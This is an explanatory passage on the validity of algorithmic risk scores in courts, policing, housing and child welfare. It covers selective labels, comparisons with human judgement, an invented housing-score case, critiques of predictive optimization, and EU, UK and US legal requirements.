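All these figures are based on recorded arrests, charges or convictions, which are imperfect measures of offending. Even with perfect records, evaluators could not see what detained defendants would have done if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, discusses this as the "selective labels" problem.

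Suppose a score flags 100 defendants. Judges jail 60 of them and release 40, and police arrest four of the 40 for violence. The measured precision is 10%. If none of the 60 would have been violent, the true figure for all 100 is 4%, and if all of them would have been, it is 64%. The judges may have jailed those 60 for a reason the score does not use, such as a threat to a witness, so they may not resemble the 40 who were released.

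Pollanen replies that including the missing cases is unlikely to vindicate the tools. In one study that used quasi-random assignment of judges, releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by only about half a percentage point. The better defence is that doubling the base rate from 3 to 6% would still leave a required ratio of about 16. Pollanen also calls the use of released defendants conservative, but if jailed defendants are more dangerous, the true base rate is higher and the required ratio is lower, which favours the tools.

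Researchers can estimate some of the missing outcomes when courts assign cases to judges at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so the outcomes of people whom only lenient judges release indicate what many of the people jailed by strict judges would have done if released. This comparison cannot show what defendants whom every judge would jail would have done.

### Outcomes that the score changes

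Acting on a correct prediction can make it look wrong. Police in England and Wales grade each domestic abuse case as standard, medium or high risk, and offer protection to victims in high-risk cases. If the protection prevents an attack, the officer's correct grade counts as a false alarm. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* notes that the data usually contain no record of what the police did, so an analyst cannot tell a prevented attack from a case that was never dangerous. Closer surveillance can also make a wrong prediction look correct if it leads to more arrests among the people flagged.

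An evaluator can estimate how much this matters by studying the effect of the intervention. Black, Grogger and colleagues (2023), in *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, found that pressing charges substantially reduced later violence, while the risk-assessment process had no discernible effect. Grogger (2024), in *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, estimates that the process reduced violence by 0.7 percentage points. A reduction that small could explain only a few of the officers' apparent false alarms. However, the estimate assumes that no unrecorded sign of danger influenced which cases officers graded as high risk. If such signs did influence the grading, the protection may have prevented more violence than estimated.

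### Comparison with human judgement

Without a score, whoever must still decide whom to release or protect relies on judgement. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that critics often ignore this and that an imperfect tool is often better than none. Their argument is strong, because low precision is a reason to abandon a tool only if the alternative is better.

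The broadest evidence favours risk assessment tools over unstructured judgement. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies that compared the two directly, covering 45,673 judgements. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better, and the result held after the researchers allowed for risk of bias.

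Domestic abuse cases show how poor human predictions can be. Officers ask the victim the questions on the DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment) form, then use their own judgement to grade the risk. In *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared these grades with later calls to Greater Manchester Police. Within a year, 11.8% of cases led to another reported incident involving an injury or a sexual offence. Officers had graded 11.2% of those cases as high risk, compared with 8.2% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Of the cases they graded as high risk, 15.6% led to such an incident.

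The best-known comparison makes the algorithms look much better than the officers, but its model flagged far more calls. The model used two years of criminal history, treated a missed case as ten times as bad as a false alarm, and reduced missed cases in the test data from 1,702 to 587. The published figures imply that it flagged about 45% of all calls, compared with the officers' 8.5%, and that only about 18% of its flags were right. Its likelihood ratio was about 1.7. When a model trained on the DASH answers flagged the same share of cases as the officers, the rate of later violence among unflagged cases fell only from 11.5% to about 11%.

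Most of the improvement therefore came from flagging many more people. That may be the right choice if protecting each person takes few resources, but no police force could give intensive help in nearly half of all cases. Grogger and colleagues propose using the model only as a first screen, followed by a more discriminating test, which has not yet been developed.

In a newer study, *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) adjusted for attacks that police action might have prevented. They could not compare strict and lenient officers, as others had compared judges, because police forces do not assign officers to cases at random. In an earlier version of the work, described in the 2024 slides, they estimated how much the intervention changed the risk in each case, then worked back to what would probably have happened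 without it. Even after the adjustment, the officers predicted poorly, and some did worse than chance.

The slides also describe what went wrong. Officers gave too much weight to striking facts, such as a threat to kill the victim. They missed the importance of alcohol and drug problems, which did predict further violence but were present in nearly 40% of incidents. They also had little training and seldom learned whether their predictions had come true.

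In the 2026 study, more skilled officers improved their predictions by using information that was not on the form, while less skilled officers made theirs worse. The results therefore do not show that human judgement is useless. The officers also had the help of a questionnaire, but the researchers call it flawed, so part of the failure was due to the form.

The evidence on judges is more mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained an algorithm on bail cases. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. No court was using the algorithm, but in simulations, following it could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court, which is far more common than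 violence.

Results were less favourable for the PSA, a score in actual use. Ben-Michael and colleagues, also in the review, found that its recommendations on cash bail led to more errors than judges made without the score. Another study found that some judges did better than an algorithm by making good use of details in the case file, though most did not.

Laboratory comparisons between people and risk scores are hard to apply to courts. The volunteers in Dressel and Farid's study, who matched COMPAS's accuracy, learned after each prediction whether they had been right. In later experiments without that feedback, people did considerably worse. The volunteers also received a short list of relevant facts, whereas a judge has to pick them out of police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner.

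Even a score that predicts better than judges may not improve their decisions. The first randomised trial in a real court covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendations about 70% of the time, but their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it.

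## Deciding whether to use, narrow or withdraw a score

The trial of the Public Safety Assessment suggests that accuracy alone isn't enough to decide whether to use a score. An organisation also has to consider what the score measures, what staff will do with it and what they would do without it. It should set this out in a short written case before anyone uses the score, when nobody yet has a reason to adjust the case to fit the results.

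### A written case for an invented score

Suppose a city rents out 10,000 homes and wants to send a debt adviser to tenants who are likely to become homeless. Its analysts train a model to predict whether the housing department will start eviction proceedings within a year. The North and South offices each manage 5,000 homes. North goes to court after eight weeks of unpaid rent, and South after sixteen. To check the score, the analysts look at who applied to the city's separate homelessness service over the following year, and find fifty households from each office's area.

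| Part of the case | What the city writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The 500 households with the highest scores are more likely than other tenants to become homeless within a year, by enough to justify a visit from a debt adviser |
| Evidence | Of the 500, 30 applied to the homelessness service (6%), compared with 70 of the other 9,500 (0.7%) |
| Strongest rival explanation | The score measures how quickly each office goes to court. North has 375 of the 500 flagged households, and 15 of them applied (4%). South has 125, and 15 of them applied (12%) |
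| Harm of a needless flag | A visit that costs £150 and may embarrass the tenant |
| Harm of a missed household | Homelessness, which costs the city £15,000 and the family much more |
| Decision | Change the outcome, drop the office as an input, and use the score only to offer advice |

The rival explanation is convincing because flagged households in North had a third of the risk of those in South, even though equal numbers of households applied from the two areas. Suppose a trial in another city found that a visit prevents one in five of these cases. The expected saving from a visit is then the household's risk × 0.2 × £15,000. For a flagged household, that is £360 in South and £120 in North, where this is less than the cost of a visit.

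The analysts retrain the model to predict applications to the homelessness service. When they test it on a later year, the rate is the same in both areas, and 45 of the top 500 households apply (9%), so a visit saves £270 on average. The new outcome misses families who move in with relatives and never apply, so the analysts plan to telephone a random sample of former tenants to find out how many do this.

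The city also decides that staff who handle evictions and transfers will not see the scores, because a 9% risk is a good enough reason to offer someone advice but a poor reason to refuse them a larger flat.

The weakest part of this case is the one-in-five figure, which is not evidence about the city's own tenants. The city could visit a random half of the 500 households and compare the two halves. But even if the visits worked, there would be only four or five fewer applications among the 250 visited households, a difference that chance could easily produce, so the city would need to pool its results with those of other cities.

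Changing the outcome a score predicts is usually best if the records contain a better one, as they did for the hospital score that predicted spending. If they don't, dropping an input can help when it reflects officials' behaviour more than the person's, as the points for police contacts did in Los Angeles. Restricting a score's use makes sense when the evidence supports a narrower claim. Heller and colleagues' model, for example, can guide offers of help to people at risk of being shot but not a search for suspects. Withdrawal is right when the errors do more harm than the correct flags prevent, or when nobody can establish what the score measures, as in Bristol, where reviewers could not find the source code.

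### The general objection to deciding by prediction

Some critics would withdraw far more scores. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the general practice of using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. Their objection does not cover crime forecasts by area or software that applies a fixed eligibility rule.

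"Against Predictive Optimization" searched 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 possible examples. It then checked eight that have serious consequences for seven faults: COMPAS, the Allegheny tool, HireVue (job performance), EAB Navigate (dropping out of college), Upstart (loan repayment), Facebook's suicide prediction, Optum's ImpactPro (medical risk) and Velogica (life insurance).

| Fault | Example or reason that Wang and colleagues give |
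|---|---|
| A good prediction need not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, which help with coursework would not change |
| The recorded outcome differs from the construct | Courts predict arrests in place of crimes |
| The people scored differ from the people in the training data | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
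| Social outcomes are hard to predict | With thousands of facts about each child, machine learning did about as well as simple models with a few variables |
| Error rates differ between groups | If base rates differ, a calibrated score cannot give both groups the same false positive rate |
| People cannot effectively contest the result | A software fault produced wrong scores in Allegheny, and the families did not know about it |
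| People adapt to the score | A proposed score for allocating donor kidneys would have given patients a reason to take less care of their own |

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every fault in every application, 56 combinations in all. They conclude that the faults come from the method itself, so new systems will probably share them. Civil-society groups now have to show that a system does harm. Wang and colleagues would shift the burden of proof to developers, who could not go ahead without satisfactory answers to 27 questions. The standard would be higher for public bodies, severe consequences, burdens such as detention, and decisions that people cannot avoid by going elsewhere.

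The evidence behind the 56 out of 56 result is uneven. It is partial or circumstantial for 34 of the combinations, including all seven for Velogica. Wang and colleagues attribute this to companies' secrecy and a lack of published research, which is plausible, but stronger evidence is still missing. They also chose eight applications that were consequential and well documented, so we can't infer from them how common the faults are among the other 39.

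One of their details about COMPAS is also doubtful. They say defendants could fake their answers to questions about attitudes, such as whether a hungry person has a right to steal. COMPAS asks such questions, but Northpointe does not list attitudes among the inputs for the general risk scale.

A score can predict an outcome without showing whether an intervention would prevent it. This is probably the most serious fault for a public body, because making the prediction more accurate does not fix it. In the housing example, improving the score would not have shown whether a debt adviser's visit prevents homelessness.

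### Judging a score against what it replaces

Defenders of scoring reply that the existing ways of deciding also have faults. The usual alternative in government programmes is fixed eligibility rules. Wang and colleagues describe Johnson and Zhang's argument that officials often write such rules with vague aims and never test whether they work. Well-organised groups can get themselves made eligible, and a family just over an income limit may get nothing. The other usual alternative is unaided human judgement, which has predicted offending less well than risk assessment tools in most direct comparisons.

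Kleinberg and colleagues, whom the same paper discusses, argue that some decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know if it will rain, because the decision doesn't affect the weather. Their main example is hip and knee replacement, which does little good if the patient dies within a year. They calculate that reassigning the riskiest 10% of Medicare operations to lower-risk patients would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

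Wang and colleagues object that about four in five of the patients who lost their operation would lose it because of a wrong prediction. This is true, but it ignores the patients who would get those operations instead. The number of operations would stay the same, and fewer would be futile. Their stronger objection is that the model predicts death, not how much each patient would gain from a new joint.

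They also suggest alternatives to both scores and unaided judgement, such as a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or broad categories that people can understand. US states used such categories to allocate the first Covid vaccines. Age groups roughly reflected predicted risk, while health workers got priority partly in recognition of the danger they had accepted. People knew roughly when their turn would come and could argue about the order.

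Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do other serious harm. Both sides therefore compare a score with its alternatives, and they disagree mainly over who must produce the evidence. For detention or the removal of a child, the agency or developer should have to produce it, because a mistake has severe consequences and the person scored cannot get the data. For an offer of help, a plausible case that the score improves on current practice seems enough to start a trial.

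Participants in a British workshop made a similar distinction. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* describes how 30 police officers, community representatives and academics discussed 13 police uses of AI in small groups. All four groups that rated reoffending scores called them unacceptable, and they objected more to the idea itself than to its execution. Three groups rated predicting who will become a victim as a medium risk, and two rated it as unacceptable. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on racial disparities, so the participants were not a cross-section of the public.

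### A million child-welfare reports

There is less evidence on how scores affect real decisions than on how accurate they are. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) used 1,028,074 reports of child maltreatment from 121 counties in eight states. Caseworkers there saw a score during an investigation, whereas Allegheny's staff use one to decide whether to investigate.

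In 116 of the counties, the product was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which estimates the chance that investigators will confirm maltreatment again within 12 months. If the estimate is above 50%, caseworkers usually re-examine the file and a supervisor reviews it.

Eiermann compared investigations in the year after each county adopted its tool with similar ones from the year before, matching children on county, race, gender, type of allegation and history. He repeated the comparison without the two months on either side of adoption, in case staff took time to start using the scores. He also ran a placebo test that treated each county as if it had adopted its tool a year earlier. The table gives the change in the share of investigated children with confirmed maltreatment, in percentage points.

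| Children | Main comparison | Without the months around adoption | False adoption date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| White | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Black | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Hispanic | −1.2 | −1.2 | +1.3 |

Investigators confirm maltreatment in about one case in five, so the overall fall is about 4% of the usual number. That fall held up in both checks, but the results by race are less reliable. The fall for Black children disappeared in the second comparison. Confirmations for Hispanic children had risen by 1.3 points around the false date, so they evidently change by that much for other reasons. The study is therefore good evidence that scoring does not always widen racial gaps, but weak evidence that it narrows them.

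Eiermann could not get the tools' scores, so he estimated each child's risk from age, gender and past reports. Among the tenth of children with the highest estimates, confirmations rose by 2.1 points. These children were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family on public assistance. The sizes of the changes within risk groups are uncertain. They average a rise of about 0.3 points across the ten groups, but the overall estimate is a fall of 0.8 points. Eiermann matched each group separately, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

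The tools were partly meant to prevent repeated maltreatment, but none of his analyses found fewer repeat confirmations. These rose by 1.3 points, and by the same amount after the false date, so the tools may not be the cause. The agency itself also decides whether to confirm maltreatment, so if supervisors looked harder at high-risk families, they may have found more of it even as less occurred.

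The data also cannot show whether the overall fall in confirmations meant fewer wrongly accused parents or more missed abuse. Still, a before-and-after comparison is the kind of test defenders of scoring ask for, and these tools did not show the benefit their buyers wanted. Since late 2018, more places have dropped such tools than have adopted them, and those that dropped them have commonly cited limited long-term results.

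### Gaps that a perfect score would leave

Some effects of scoring come from the rule for sharing out a service and would remain even if the score had no errors. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two such rules. Strict ranking serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, while weighted shares give each category a fixed part of the supply.

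They apply both rules to shelter figures from a large North American city, with families taking priority over single adults. If there is housing for 5% of the shelter population, strict ranking houses 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of everyone else, because more of the refugee claimants are in families. The gap is only about one percentage point, but it makes a refugee claimant 26% more likely to be housed. Reserving 70% of the housing for families and 30% for single adults reduces this relative difference to 13%.

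Moon and Guha warn that relative gaps can become "explosive" when resources are scarce. In a simple case like this one, though, there is a limit. While all the housing goes to families, each group's chance of getting some is proportional to the share of its members who are in families:

refugees' chance / others' chance = share of refugees in families / share of others in families

As housing becomes scarcer, the relative gap between the groups grows until families take all the housing. After that, the gap stays the same because the amount of housing cancels out. The gap becomes extreme only if one group has almost nobody in the top category.

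Moon and Guha do not reject prioritising. Their example cannot show whether the 26% is unfair, because they had no data on need. If shelters do more harm to families than to single adults, such a gap may be an acceptable result of the policy.

### Whether harm can make a score invalid

Messick thought that consequences are part of validity because people interpret scores in order to act on them. A label such as "high risk" contains a judgement about what should happen next, and staff may read more into it than the developers intended. Harm can also reveal a fault in the measure. If the city's debt advisers had complained that they kept meeting tenants in North who were in no danger of losing their homes, the analysts might have discovered that office's court policy.

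Some testing specialists object that this mixes measurement with policy. Suppose the city began to use its repaired score to refuse transfers. The score would predict homelessness as well as before, but anyone who counted all consequences when judging validity would have to call it less valid. Two evaluators could also agree on every fact and still disagree about validity because one cared more about the cost to taxpayers.

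Messick answers much of this objection, since he counted harm against validity only if the score missed part of the construct or included something irrelevant. By that rule, the gap between refugee claimants and others in the shelter example is a matter of policy. But the rule can be hard to apply. The highest-risk children in Eiermann's study had more confirmations and were more often poor. The extra confirmations count against the score's validity if it responded to poverty itself, but not if those children really were in more danger and an accurate score led to closer scrutiny under the policy. An evaluator would need other evidence, such as records of injuries, to tell which explanation is right.

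A written case can satisfy both sides by listing harms in a separate entry and stating whether a fault in the measure caused each one. The evaluator can then judge the measurement separately, and nobody can leave out the harms by claiming they are another department's responsibility.

### What the law requires of police and public bodies

The European Union's AI Act bans using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. This is one of the Act's first bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The law firm Wiggin gives the example of police who predict crime only from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

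The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts about criminal activity. A reoffending score that helps an official weigh someone's convictions would therefore probably be lawful. The ban also excludes forecasts about places and predictions of administrative offences, and the second exclusion may cover some welfare-fraud scores.

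Police and court scores that are not banned generally count as "high-risk", as do many scores used to decide access to essential services. Their developers will have to look for and correct biases and allow for human oversight. Public authorities will have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using one, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*.

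These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The law firm DLA Piper gives the new date for these uses as 2 December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the existing bans stayed in force.

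The same regulation lets more organisations process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, under strict conditions. This should make it easier for European agencies to compare people from different groups who have the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did in the United States.

Older laws apply in the meantime. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to adjust or stop using OxRec, a reoffending score it used about 44,000 times a year. An investigation had found that the tool gave the wrong risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broke privacy law.

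British rules on police algorithms are mostly voluntary. Since December 2024, central government departments have had to publish details of the algorithmic tools they use. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* notes that police forces do not have to, and that only two police entries had appeared by 2025. Advice about validity can take years to have an effect. In 2022 the College of Policing recommended replacing the DASH domestic abuse form with one that predicts better, but 20 of 39 forces were still using DASH in August 2025. Equality law does bind the police, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had not done enough to check its facial recognition software for bias.

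In the United States, state courts, county agencies and city police mostly follow state and local rules. In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court required presentence reports with COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including one that nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to document whether the data suit the purpose, but that instruction does not bind states or cities.

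None of these rules clearly requires evidence of construct validity. Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest, requiring developers of high-risk systems to state their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer could arguably comply by writing that arrests represent offending, without showing how well they do. Colorado's insurance regulation has a similar weakness because it sets no test. A public body that wants stronger evidence can make a written validity case a condition of the contract when it buys a score.
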